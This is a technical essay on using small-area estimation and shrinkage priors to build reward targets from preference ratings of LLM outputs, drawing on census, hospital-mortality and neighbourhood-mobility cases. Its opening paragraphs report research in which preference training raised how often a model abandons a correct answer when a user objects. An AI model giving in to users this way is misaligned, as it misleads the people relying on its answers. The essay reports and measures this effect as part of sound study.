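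A policy can also pick up habits that no single response shows. Blank and colleagues measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training only on the pairs of responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs gave 0.6%. The 32B model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. Yet a search of the full dataset found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not wrongly give in during any of them.

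Across 15 pairs of generators, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the policy's rate. GPT-judged pairs alone raised the rate less than half as much as the full Olmo 3 data did. In Tülu 3, where a judge had chosen all the pairs, the original DPO stage slightly lowered the rate. When Blank's group replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models and labelled them by model size, the rate more than doubled.

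## Better targets from small-area estimation

Labeling model A's answer as better on every prompt produces errors on tasks where A is usually weaker, and when its rival is a strong newcomer. Milder shrinkage toward the same averages causes smaller errors of the same kind. A better target would vary by type of task and, for a newcomer, would use whatever developers know about the model before anyone rates its responses.

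A national survey may question enough people to give a precise figure for the country but only a handful in each small town. Governments need figures for the towns too, and statisticians call the methods for producing them *small-area estimation*. Leaderboard data have the same problem. If a generator has 3,000 ratings spread evenly over 600 types of task, such as legal questions in Portuguese, its overall average is precise, but each *cell*, meaning one generator's answers to one type of task, has only five ratings.

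### Incomes in small places

The best-known method comes from a programme that shared US federal revenue with local governments. The Census Bureau had to estimate income per person in each jurisdiction from a 20% sample of the 1970 census (Fay, 2024, *The Area-Level Model*). The estimates were very noisy for small places, with a typical error of about 30% for a place with 100 people (Rao and Molina, *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*). For places with fewer than 500 people, the Bureau had been using the county's average instead, which amounts to a shrinkage weight of 1.

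In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a model that uses both the local sample and other facts about the place, its *covariates*. For place $i$, let $y_i$ be the sample estimate, $\theta_i$ the true value and $x_i$ the list of covariates. The model is

$$y_i=\theta_i+e_i,\qquad \theta_i=x_i^\top\beta+v_i.$$

The sampling error $e_i$ has a variance $V_i$, which the model treats as known. The coefficients $\beta$ are the same for all places, and $v_i$ is the part of a place's true value that the covariates don't explain. If $v_i$ has variance $T$, the best estimate is

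$$\hat\theta_i=(1-B_i)\,y_i+B_i\,x_i^\top\hat\beta,\qquad B_i=\frac{V_i}{V_i+T}.$$

This is the earlier shrinkage formula with a regression prediction in place of the common average. Fay and Herriot estimated $T$ by trying values until the squared residuals, each divided by $T+V_i$, added up to the number of places minus the number of coefficients.

They worked with the logarithm of income and tried several sets of covariates. With only the county's income as a covariate, $T$ was 0.138 in South Dakota. Adding income from tax returns, for both the place and the county, reduced it to 0.014. For a place with 200 people, $V$ is 0.045, so the weight on the prediction rises from 25% to 76%. Better covariates therefore lead to stronger shrinkage. The estimate for an unusual place can still be unusual, because the prediction now uses data about the place itself.

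In 1973 the Bureau recorded every resident's income in a random sample of places, which made it possible to check the estimates. Rao and Molina give the average errors.

| Population | Places | Local sample | Fay–Herriot | County average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 17 | 28.6% | 22.0% | 31.6% |
| 500 to 999 | 7 | 19.1% | 15.6% | 19.3% |

This is a small test, and in the smallest places the Fay–Herriot estimate was closer to the check value than the local sample was in only 10 of 17 cases. Its average error was smaller because it avoided some very large errors. It was also consistently too high, since the 1970 census data included imputed values for missing incomes and the check data did not. The Bureau adopted the method anyway, and Fay notes that Herriot also persuaded the Bureau to sample small places more heavily in 1980.

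*Area-level Models for Small Area Estimation* reports that the Bureau has regularly used the model in its Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates. These include the number of poor school-age children in each county, which was used to help distribute over $7 billion in 1997–98. The covariates include food stamp records, tax data and the previous census. Rao and Molina report that the county estimates differed from the 1990 census by 16.4% on average, compared with about 26% for two simpler methods that carried forward the pattern of the 1980 census. Like the 1980 pattern, a generator's old average is past evidence that current covariates could improve on.

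### A cell with five ratings

For preference data, the simplest covariates are the generator and the task type. The prediction for a cell is then the overall average plus a generator effect and a task effect. The remainder $v$ is the generator-by-task interaction.

Suppose model A has five rated answers to medical questions, and they average 8.2. The overall average is 6, A's generator effect is +1 and medical answers score 0.2 points below others, so the prediction is 6.8. One generator's ratings have a variance of 4, which gives a mean of five a sampling variance of 0.8. (This is slightly too high, because the 4 includes differences between task types.) If the interaction has a variance of 0.4, then

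$$B=\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.4}=\frac23,\qquad \hat\theta=\tfrac13(8.2)+\tfrac23(6.8)\approx 7.27.$$

With fifty ratings and the same average, the estimate would be 7.97, and with no ratings it would be 6.8. The cell estimate can replace A's overall average of 7 as the target for single responses. If we keep the earlier weight of 0.75, a new medical answer by A with a rating of 8 gets 7.45 instead of 7.25.

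Cells matter more when the interaction is larger. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, fitted a hierarchical model to the scores of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. Differences between models made up 66.7% of the variance on tests of knowledge and understanding. On reasoning tests, the interaction between model and benchmark was the largest part, at 46.3%. If preferences behave like accuracy, a single average per generator would be a reasonable target for knowledge and understanding tasks but a poor one for reasoning tasks.

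The regression doesn't have to be linear. *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2019) allows any method that predicts the true value from the covariates, and proves that the error the regression adds is at most $B^2$ times its mean squared error. The factor is $B^2$ because an error in the prediction shifts the estimate by only $B$ times that error. In A's medical cell, a prediction half a point too low makes the estimate a third of a point too low.

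### Limiting how far an estimate can move

A cell can differ from its prediction by much more than expected from $T$, for example when a developer has trained a model specially for medicine. Fay and Herriot guarded against such cases with a compromise based on the limited translation rule, which Efron and Morris had proposed earlier in the 1970s. The rule shrinks the raw figure as usual but never moves it by more than $k$ standard errors.

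With $k=1$, the estimate for the medical cell can move by at most 0.89 points. Ordinary shrinkage would move it by 0.93, so the limit applies and the estimate becomes 7.31.

Schoch gives formulas for the benefits and drawbacks of this rule. If the normal model is correct, a limit of one standard error loses about 9% of the average improvement in this cell, raising the mean squared error from 0.27 to 0.31. But the expected squared error can't exceed $(1+k^2)V$, or 1.6 here, however exceptional the cell is, whereas ordinary shrinkage has no such bound. The limit seems well worth using when nobody is sure that the prior fits new models.

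### Reporting the error

The formula $V(1-B)$ gives the medical cell a mean squared error of 0.27, but this is correct only if the regression coefficients and $T$ are known exactly. Small-area statisticians report a larger figure with three parts. Suppose there are eight generators and five task types, with five ratings in each of the 40 cells. Rao and Molina's formulas then give roughly these values.

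| Source of error | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise and interaction, $V(1-B)$ | 0.27 |
| Estimating the generator and task effects | 0.16 |
| Estimating $T$ | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.50 |

The third row counts the uncertainty about $T$ twice because $V(1-B)$ tends to be too small when $T$ is estimated. The total gives a standard error of 0.71 points, compared with 0.52 from the first row alone and 0.89 for the raw average. The second and third rows would shrink with more cells and the same number of coefficients.

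Even this total treats the sampling variance $V$ as known, and *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* (2014) notes that this assumption makes the reported error too small. Five ratings are too few to estimate a variance reliably, so statisticians usually smooth the variances across areas. For the 1991 Canadian census, for example, they predicted each group's sampling variance from its size. Pooling the variance of ratings over many cells would do the same for preference data.

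### Adding up to a trusted total

The weighted average of the cell estimates can differ from the overall estimate, even when the overall estimate is much more reliable. *Benchmarking* (unrelated to AI benchmarks) adjusts the cell estimates until the two match. Suppose half of all requests to model A are about coding, a fifth are medical and the rest are mixed, and A's estimates for these cells are 7.0, 7.27 and 6.4. Weighted by their shares, they average 6.87. If thousands of ratings collected in the same proportions show that A's true average is 7, the simplest correction adds 0.13 to each cell.

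Statisticians can make estimates match several sets of totals at once. In the Canadian census example, they estimated how many people the census had missed in 96 combinations of province, age group and sex. They then rescaled the estimates to agree with reliable totals for each province and for each age–sex group, a procedure called raking. Preference data have the same two-way structure, with averages for each generator and each task. CHARM's separate offsets for each kind of prompt also match scores to outside figures.

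Benchmarking protects against errors shared by all of a generator's cells, as long as the total is accurate and weights the cells sensibly. An average over Arena votes reflects the questions that Arena's visitors ask, which may not resemble the prompts used in training.

Matching the total doesn't correct the spread between cells. *Constrained Small Area Estimators Based on M-quantile Methods* points out that a collection of small-area estimates often misrepresents how much the true values vary. In the example, the true interactions have a variance of 0.4, but their shrunken estimates have a variance of only 0.13. Adding the same amount to every cell doesn't change the variance of the estimates.

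### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have begun to use these models to measure language models, though mostly to estimate accuracy. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework from the UK AI Security Institute for test results with a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at questions from different subjects. The framework partially pools results across these levels and returns a full distribution for each quantity. A later study using the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares the hierarchical model with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount and structure of the data than the bootstrap's.

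The gains are often in the margins of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed models, which are regressions with partially pooled effects, to separate sources of variance and estimate each question's difficulty. According to NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, well-specified mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods but estimated their uncertainty more efficiently. Mixed models also rely on more assumptions.

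*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example of how much those assumptions can matter. Two models, X and Y, take three tests with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Y's true accuracy on the first test is 52.5%, against 50% for X, and the two are equally accurate on the others. In the simulated results, Y gets 115 of the 200 questions right on the first test, and every other score is exactly half. Resampling the questions gives an interval of −1.0 to 5.9 percentage points for Y's average lead, so it can't establish that Y is better. The hierarchical model gives an interval of 0.3 to 2.1 points, which correctly puts Y ahead.

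However, its prior already favoured Y. The prior counts for about as much as 4,000 extra questions on each test, of which X gets 50% right and Y 52.5%. It lowers Y's score on the first test from 57.5% to 52.7%, very close to the truth. It also raises Y's score on the second test, where Y has no advantage, from 50% to 50.7%. If X and Y had given identical results on all three tests, the prior would still have put Y about 1.2 points ahead, with an interval that excludes zero. Longjohn and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration and used a much vaguer prior for real data. But a developer who sets a strong prior from a model's past record would get the same effect.

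One safeguard is to compute the estimate under a range of plausible priors and report the range of results, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does. If the prediction for A's medical cell could lie between 6.4 and 7.2, the estimate would lie between 7.0 and 7.53. The paper's model also pools only within broad domains, so results on Python help to estimate performance in C++ but results on law do not.

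A cell's ratings also carry less information when its prompts resemble one another. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped test prompts by the similarity of their text and estimated a single success rate for each group. In tests of attacks on two small models, this reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. Treating every prompt as independent had overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the five medical questions are near copies of one another, a sampling variance of 0.8 is too low and the cell's estimate should be shrunk more.

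### Which facts about a generator belong in the prior

Covariates matter most for new models. When a place has no sample, small-area statisticians use the regression prediction alone, and they can do the same for a model without ratings. Suppose a regression on facts about the generators explains 60% of the variance between them, which reduces the unexplained variance from 1 to 0.4, and predicts an average of 7.5 for model C. The estimate for C's response with a rating of 8 then rises from 6.8 to 7.66, and its mean squared error falls from 1.2 to about 0.95, ignoring errors in the regression.

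Those errors may be large because PRISM has only 21 generators, while Fay and Herriot had more than 500 small places in each of several states. A regression with ten covariates could fit 21 averages closely and still predict the next model badly, so 21 generators can support two or three good covariates at most.

Scores on tasks that a program can check are probably the best candidates. They measure what the model itself can do, they are available on the day of release, and no rater's taste affects them. They don't have to measure the same thing as the ratings. Fay and colleagues used police records to improve state estimates from a survey of crime victims, even though the records omit crimes that nobody reported. But the relationship between the two measures must stay stable, and Fay warns that it can change over the years. It would change here if developers trained models to do well on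 the tests in the regression.

Model size is also a property of the model, but many companies keep it secret, and the earlier experiments with size labels included larger models that gave worse answers. Release date is easy to find and tends to help newcomers. If models improve by half a point a year, a regression with the date as a covariate starts a new model above the average of its predecessors. A developer can defend either covariate if the data support its coefficient. A generator's number of ratings may also predict quality, but it often depends on the model's existing reputation.

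The developer's name is harder to justify as a covariate. It may well predict quality, since a company's models share data, methods and staff. But suppose two newcomers have the same size, release date and test scores, and one comes from a company whose earlier models averaged 0.8 points more than their covariates predicted. If the prior includes that difference in full, the same answer with the same rating gets about 0.55 points more when that company's model writes it. Nothing in the evidence about the two models themselves supports this. A new company can't get such a bonus until it has a record.

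Part of the 0.8 points may reflect preference rather than quality. AI judges often favour models from their own family, and raters may have grown used to one company's style. The coefficient for the company's name would carry that preference over to the company's next model. Popularity and the same raters' average score have a similar problem, because they repeat the opinions that the estimate is supposed to refine.

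The income data suggest a way to test whether a prior over generators needs the developer's name. A place's county is a little like a model's developer in that it identifies the group the place belongs to, and on its own it left a lot unexplained. Tax returns from the place and its county reduced the unexplained variance in South Dakota by 90%. Someone building a prior over generators can fit the regression with test scores first, then add the developer's name and check whether $T$ falls much further on models left out of the fit. The name can be dropped if $T$ doesn't. Otherwise, the name is a proxy for something the other covariates miss, and comparing the companies' models on the tasks where the predictions fail may reveal what to measure instead.

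## When the amount of data is related to quality

Even a well-chosen prior is wrong for some generators. Suppose a company replaces model A with a better version under the same name. A's past ratings average 7, but its new responses average 8, and shrinkage keeps pulling their estimated rewards toward 7.

If the target is wrong by an amount $d$, every estimate for that generator is off by an extra $Bd$ in the same direction. With the usual weight $B=V/(V+T)$, the mean squared error becomes

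$$(1-B)^2V+B^2T+B^2d^2=V(1-B)+B^2d^2.$$

A raw rating has an error of $V$, so shrinkage still helps as long as $B^2d^2$ is less than $BV$, which means

$$d^2<\frac{V}{B}=V+T.$$

The break-even point is therefore where $d^2$ equals the noise variance plus the true variance. In the running example these add up to 4, so the target can be wrong by up to 2 points before a raw rating becomes the better estimate.

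| Target too low by | Responses underscored by, on average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 5.81 |

For the new version of A, $d$ is 1. The error still falls from 3 to 1.31, but A's responses are scored 0.75 points too low on average.

Two points is a generous limit, but it applies to a single response. When we average over responses, the rating errors partly cancel but the error in the target remains. If we want the average quality of $n$ responses by the same generator, each with one rating, shrinkage only helps when $d^2$ is below $(V+T)/n$. With a hundred responses, the target can be wrong by only 0.2 points. Training adds up the effects of many responses, so a small constant error can do more harm than we would expect from the mean squared error.

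The weight $B$ allows for generators that differ from the prior at random, but not for a whole class of generators that differ from it in the same direction. The damage is greatest if that class has little data, because the overall average hardly affects the estimates for incumbents. If the average is a bad target, nearly all the error falls on generators with few ratings. Ordinary shrinkage assumes that the amount of data on a generator is unrelated to its quality, which would keep this error from being systematic, but the assumption often fails.

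### Medicare's small hospitals

It failed for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, on its Hospital Compare website. From 2007, the site published each hospital's adjusted 30-day death rate for heart attack patients. Many hospitals treat only a few such patients a year. A hospital with two patients can only have a raw death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so readers can learn almost nothing about its care from that rate.

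Medicare therefore used a hierarchical model that adjusted for patients' age and illnesses, treated the remaining hospital effects as draws from one normal distribution, and shrank each hospital's estimate toward the national average. Silber (2019) calculated the resulting weights in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*. For the 20% of hospitals with the fewest patients, the national average made up about 95% of the estimate. Even for very large hospitals, it generally made up more than half.

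Hospitals that treat few heart attacks tend to have higher death rates. Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, found this in 734,972 heart attack admissions to 4,128 hospitals, after adjusting for patients' risks. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals and showed that Medicare's model underestimated deaths at small hospitals. Patients at the smallest fifth of hospitals had a 50% higher risk of death than those at the largest fifth, yet Medicare's website rated thousands of small hospitals as average.

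This error can be detected only by pooling patients from many small hospitals, because the handful of deaths at any one of them is compatible with almost any death rate.

### Putting volume into the prior

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, proposed a remedy. They replaced the single national average with one that depends on a hospital's volume, meaning the number of heart attack patients it treated under Medicare in three years:

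$$\mu_h=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\log(\text{volume}_h+1).$$

This model applies the Fay–Herriot idea to the log-odds of death, with volume as the covariate. The estimate of $\gamma_1$ was −0.106, so doubling the volume lowers the odds of death by about 7%. George's group also tried replacing the straight line with a flexible curve, and then added features such as nurses per bed.

They fitted the models to two years of data and tested them on the next six months. The test set included all 1,302 patients from the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals, each matched with five similar patients from the highest-volume fifth. The table compares the share who died with the models' predictions for the same patients.

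| | Lowest volume | Highest volume |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| One national average | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Average depends on volume (straight line) | 28.4% | 20.7% |
| Curve for volume, plus other features | 29.6% | 21.0% |

A model with one national average misses most of the difference between small and large hospitals. The straight-line model came closest in this comparison, but the fullest model predicted best over the whole test period.

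The change also alters how individual hospitals are classified. A model of the type Medicare uses classed 30 of 4,396 hospitals as having high mortality, while the fullest model classed 1,028 that way. Of the 1,116 hospitals in the lowest-volume quarter, 906 moved from average to high mortality, and none was classed as low.

### The case against using volume

A small hospital with excellent care would struggle to escape such a verdict, because its few patients count for little and its estimate depends mostly on how other small hospitals perform. George and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They recommend publishing the uncertainty with each estimate and looking for other features that distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones.

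Medicare had already asked a committee of statisticians for advice. In the white paper *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), the committee supported hierarchical models and made it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on hospital features. It was wary of using volume as one of those features, partly because doing so would be unfair to good small hospitals. Volume can also be a consequence of quality, since a hospital with a poor record may lose patients. Small hospitals may also look worse than they are if the adjustment for illness fits their patients badly.

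The committee therefore preferred features such as the number of beds, which doesn't depend on recent results in the same way. It also thought that volume from an earlier period would probably be fine to use. George's group later found that death rates were also strongly associated with the number of beds.

Results also vary a lot around the average difference between small and large hospitals. *Mortality Linked to Hospital Volume in Acute Conditions* (Muise, 2010) quotes a volume study's statement that many patients at low-volume hospitals had excellent outcomes. The strength of the relationship differs between illnesses too. For sepsis, *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* pooled 17 studies and found that the odds of dying in hospital were only 10% lower at high-volume hospitals.

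Silber replies that a target based on similar hospitals is less biased on average. Using a single national average also hides excellent small hospitals, because it makes nearly all small hospitals look average. This argument is good if the aim is to tell patients what to expect, but weaker if the aim is to penalise bad hospitals, where a false accusation may be worse than a missed problem.

Strong shrinkage does reduce the risk of wrongly classing a hospital as low quality. OR Manager (2016), a trade publication, reported a study in which hierarchical models missed 90.6% of the low-quality hospitals among those with few cases, compared with 65.3% for models without a hierarchy. But of the hospitals that the models without a hierarchy classed as low quality, 38.9% were actually average, compared with 5.3% for the hierarchical models.

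According to Silber, Medicare had still not changed its approach by 2019. The dispute was partly about the purpose of the published number, and a better statistical model can't settle that question.

### When noisier estimates belong to better places

More data can also go with lower quality. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from low-income families in each US neighbourhood fare as adults. One measure is the chance that a Black child whose parents are at the 25th percentile of income will reach the top fifth. Neighbourhoods with many such families have precise estimates, but they also tend to be poorer and offer children worse prospects. The noisiest estimates therefore come disproportionately from better neighbourhoods, and shrinking them toward a common average makes them too low.

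Chen's remedy, called CLOSE, lets the prior depend on precision. Let $Y$ be a neighbourhood's estimate and $\sigma$ its standard error. CLOSE first uses regression to find how the average and the variance of $Y$ change with $\sigma$. This gives a target $m(\sigma)$, and subtracting the noise variance gives the variance of the true values,

$$s^2(\sigma)=\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\sigma)-\sigma^2.$$

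It then rescales every estimate to $(Y-m(\sigma))/s(\sigma)$. The method assumes that on this scale the true values have the same distribution at every level of precision, so ordinary empirical Bayes works again. The last step converts the results back to the original scale. If the distribution is normal, the three steps amount to

$$\hat\theta=(1-B)\,Y+B\,m(\sigma),\qquad B=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2(\sigma)}.$$

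This is the usual formula, except that the target and the true variance depend on $\sigma$. Chen's preferred version also estimates the shape of the distribution from the data.

In simulations based on 15 measures from the Atlas, Chen compared each method's reduction in mean squared error with the largest possible reduction. When all methods used neighbourhood covariates, CLOSE achieved over 90% of the possible reduction on every measure, while ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average. Without covariates, the medians were 87% for CLOSE and 30% for ordinary shrinkage. Good covariates therefore fix much of the problem with ordinary shrinkage, but not all of it.

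Ordinary shrinkage without covariates was sometimes less accurate than the raw estimates, partly because it gave precise estimates more weight in the common average. The neighbourhoods with the most data therefore largely set the target for those with the least.

A developer can make the same mistake by averaging over ratings instead of generators. Suppose two of ten generators average 7.5 and have 90% of the ratings, and the other eight average about 5.6. The average over generators is 6, but the average over ratings is 7.3, which is 1.7 points too high as a target for the other eight.

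Chen also tested how well the methods pick the best neighbourhoods. A programme in Seattle had used shrunken estimates to choose neighbourhoods in the top third and help low-income families move there. To imitate this choice on a larger scale, Chen made two noisy copies of each estimate with independent errors, picked neighbourhoods using one copy and evaluated the picks with the other. Switching from ordinary shrinkage to CLOSE typically improved the picks 3.2 times as much as switching from raw estimates to ordinary shrinkage. For a few measures, ordinary shrinkage picked worse neighbourhoods than the raw estimates did, but it picked better ones on the measure that the Seattle programme had used, where precision and mobility were less strongly related.

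CLOSE estimates two curves and a distribution, so PRISM's 21 generators are too few for it. Splitting each generator's data by task type gives more cells, but cells from the same generator are not independent.

### Generators that nobody has rated

Some units have no data at all, and the reason may again be related to their quality. In *Small Area Estimation Under Informative Probability Sampling of Areas*, Pfeffermann and Sverchkov treat this as *informative sampling*. Sampling is informative if a unit's chance of selection is related to its true value even after accounting for the covariates. The units in the sample then differ systematically from those outside it.

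Their example is a survey of school districts that selects large districts more often, although small ones have better results. Let $u$ be a district's deviation from the average, with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and suppose the logarithm of district size changes by $A$ for each unit of $u$. If the survey selects $m$ of $M$ districts in proportion to size, the selected districts deviate from the average by $A\sigma_u^2$. The gap between the selected districts and the rest is

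$$A\sigma_u^2\,\frac{M}{M-m}.$$

Here $A$ is negative, so a prediction based on the selected districts is too low for the others. Shrinkage still works for the selected districts, because their true values remain normally distributed with the same variance, and the sample average is the right target for them.

For generators, the gap can have either sign. Suppose a platform collects ratings for 20 of 100 models, and each extra point of quality makes a model about 65% more likely to be chosen for rating ($A=0.5$). If quality has a variance of 1 across generators, the rated models average 0.5 points above the mean of the whole group and the unrated ones 0.125 below it. The rated models' average is then 0.625 points too high as a starting estimate for an unrated model. If the unrated models are mostly new and better than their predecessors, the estimate will be too low.

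When the selection probabilities are known, Pfeffermann and Sverchkov's method can correct for them. To predict the average of the unselected units, it gives each selected unit a weight of $1/\pi-1$, where $\pi$ is that unit's probability of selection. A model with a one-in-ten chance of selection gets a weight of 9, because for each such model in the sample there are about nine outside it. This only works for models that could have been selected. A model released after the ratings came in had no chance of selection, so no weighting of the older models can make them represent it.

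Selection can also bias a generator's own average. In PRISM, only people who already liked a model rated it after the opening turn. Averaging only the opening turns avoids this bias. On public platforms, users may vote mainly when an answer delights or annoys them. *Small Area Estimation Under Informative Sampling and Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, by Sverchkov and Pfefferman, extends the earlier method to cases where the reason for not responding is related to what the answer would have been.

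### Unpopular or merely new

A generator's number of ratings is harder to interpret than a hospital's volume. If a platform shows popular generators more often and stops showing weak ones, good generators may have many ratings and weak ones few. But a strong new generator also has few ratings, because it is new.

Suppose ten generators have hardly any ratings. Eight are old models that average 5, and two are newcomers that average 7. The table compares different targets for their responses, using the newcomer's weight of 0.6 from the running example. The last column gives the extra squared error from the wrong target, averaged over all ten generators.

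| Target | Old models | Newcomers | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average, 6 | 0.60 too high | 0.60 too low | 0.36 |
| Average of these ten, 5.4 | 0.24 too high | 0.96 too low | 0.23 |
| Separate averages, 5 and 7 | correct | correct | 0 |

Letting the target depend on the number of ratings, as George's group did with volume, lowers the target from 6 to 5.4. The estimates become more accurate on average, but each newcomer loses another 0.36 points. This correction would pass a test like the one with the matched patients, because the average estimate for the ten models is now right.

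If eight of the ten were newcomers and only two were old, their average would be 6.6. The same correction would then raise the target and leave the newcomers only 0.24 points too low.

We can use release dates to distinguish the two kinds of model. The regression can then compare a newcomer with other models at the same age, or use the number of ratings per week instead of the total. The committee's suggestion of using volume from an earlier period doesn't help with newcomers, because they have no data from an earlier period.

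Model C, whose true average is 8, is better than most newcomers. When its response gets a rating of 8, the estimate is 6.8 if the target is the overall average, 6.44 if it is the average of models with few ratings, and 7.4 if it is the average of newcomers. The newcomer average is the best of these targets but is still a point too low for C, and only C's own ratings or better covariates could show that.

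Once newcomers have collected a few hundred ratings from a representative set of prompts, developers can measure the error for them as a group by comparing each model's average rating with the target that the prior gave it at release. If newcomers are one point better than their targets on average, a weight of 0.6 on the target has made the scores of their first responses 0.6 points too low. That error would not show up in a test over all ratings, since most of those belong to incumbents.

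## What shrinkage does to rankings and to exceptional responses

Shrinkage can underrate good responses even when the prior is right about every generator. We assume that the averages of models A and B and all the variances in the running example are correct, to separate this effect from that of a bad target.

### When the order can change

Shrinkage preserves the order of two responses by the same generator with one rating each, because it multiplies the gap between them by $1-B$, as it does when it pulls rewards toward a prompt's average. This covers most of reinforcement learning, where a single policy writes all the competing answers. PEBS left pairwise accuracy unchanged for a similar reason. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, prove more generally that if all scores are equally precise and all true values come from the same distribution, selecting by estimate or by the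 probability of being among the best gives the same list as selecting by raw score.

The order can change when the numbers of ratings differ. Suppose one of A's responses has a single rating of 9 and another has three ratings that average 8.5. The weights are 0.75 and 0.5, so the estimates are 7.5 and 7.75, and the second response moves ahead. Efron and Morris give a more extreme example from a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more infections than expected, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut its excess to 3.5% and moved it to twelfth place. The second-place city had an excess of 21% with a standard error of 4 points, so shrinkage reduced its excess only to 19%, and it moved to first place.

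Shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses from different generators even when both have the same number of ratings, but more ratings can restore the original order. Suppose a response by A gets a 6 and a response by B gets an 8. Shrinkage may rank A's response higher at first, but B's can move ahead as more ratings come in, even if both averages stay the same.

| Ratings per response | Weight on the generator's average | A's estimate | B's estimate |
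|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 6.13 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 6.60 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.75 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 7.38 |

B's response ranks first only from three ratings on. With $n$ ratings each, it needs a lead of more than

$$\frac{V}{nT}\,(m_A-m_B)=\frac{4.5}{n}$$

points, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the generators' averages.

Ranking A's response first after one rating is still the better choice, because it is truly better about 70% of the time. But if we draw one response from each model and rate each once, B's response has the higher estimate in only 1.7% of pairs, although it is truly better in 14% and has the higher rating in 30%. A developer who turned these estimates into preference labels would get almost the same dataset as one who always preferred A without reading the responses.

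### A pass mark of 7

Suppose a developer trains only on responses with an estimate of at least 7. The table shows how often each model's responses reach that threshold based on a single rating. Model C, the newcomer, still has its starting target of 6.

| Generator | Truly 7 or better | Rating of 7 or more | Estimate of 7 or more | Rating needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (average 7) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 7.0 |
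| B (average 5.5) | 6.7% | 22.7% | 0.13% | 11.5 |
| C (average 8) | 84% | 69% | 40% | 8.5 |

The scale ends at 10, so no response by B can pass with only one rating. A response by B would need two ratings averaging 9.25 or three averaging 8.5. The 0.13% comes from the normal model, which allows ratings above 10.

Neither cutoff does well with B. Of 1,000 responses from B, 67 should pass. The cutoff on raw ratings keeps 227, but only 40 of those should pass. The cutoff on estimates keeps about one and loses nearly all of the 67. If keeping a bad response is as harmful as losing a good one, the cutoff on estimates is still better, with 67 mistakes compared with 214.

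Developers may not weigh the two mistakes equally. Gu and Koenker's approach is to select a response if the probability that its true quality reaches the cutoff $c$ is high enough:

$$P(\theta\ge c\mid y)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the loss from a wrong selection divided by the loss from a miss. A response by B rated 10 has an estimate of 6.63, but a 33% chance of truly being 7 or better. If a miss is three times as bad as a wrong selection, the required probability is 25%, and B's responses pass if rated about 9.2 or higher. The same rule accepts A's responses rated as low as 4.7, so the training data would contain many more mediocre answers by A.

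Probabilities can also favour a newcomer over an incumbent with a slightly higher estimate. If C's response gets a 9 and A's gets an 8, their estimates are 7.2 and 7.25. But C's estimate is more uncertain, so C's response has a 23% chance of being 8 or better, compared with 19% for A's.

When items are ranked by their probability of exceeding a cutoff, the cutoff has to match the goal. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, 5% of the items are far better than the rest, and the scores differ widely in precision. Ranking items by their probability of being above zero finds 39% of the best ones, while ranking them by their probability of being in the top 5% finds 69%. The first ranking places items that are almost certainly a little above zero ahead of items that may be excellent.

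No rule can select reliably from very noisy scores. Gu and Koenker calculate that when the noise variance equals the true variance, about 53% of the items selected as the top tenth don't belong there, even if the selection uses the correct prior. Among one generator's responses in the running example, the noise variance is three times the true variance, and the share is about two thirds.

### Estimates that are too close together

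B's estimates almost never reach 7 because they vary much less than the true qualities do. Ratings of one generator's responses have a variance of $V+T$, and shrinkage multiplies their distances from the average by $1-B$. The estimates therefore have a variance of

$$(1-B)^2(V+T)=(1-B)\,T,$$

which is 0.25 in the example, compared with a true variance of 1. The missing part, $BT$, equals the uncertainty that remains about each response. Some of B's responses with a rating of 8 are really worth 7.5 and others 5, but all of them get 6.13, the average for such responses. This is the best guess for each one, but a list of such guesses greatly understates how many excellent responses there are.

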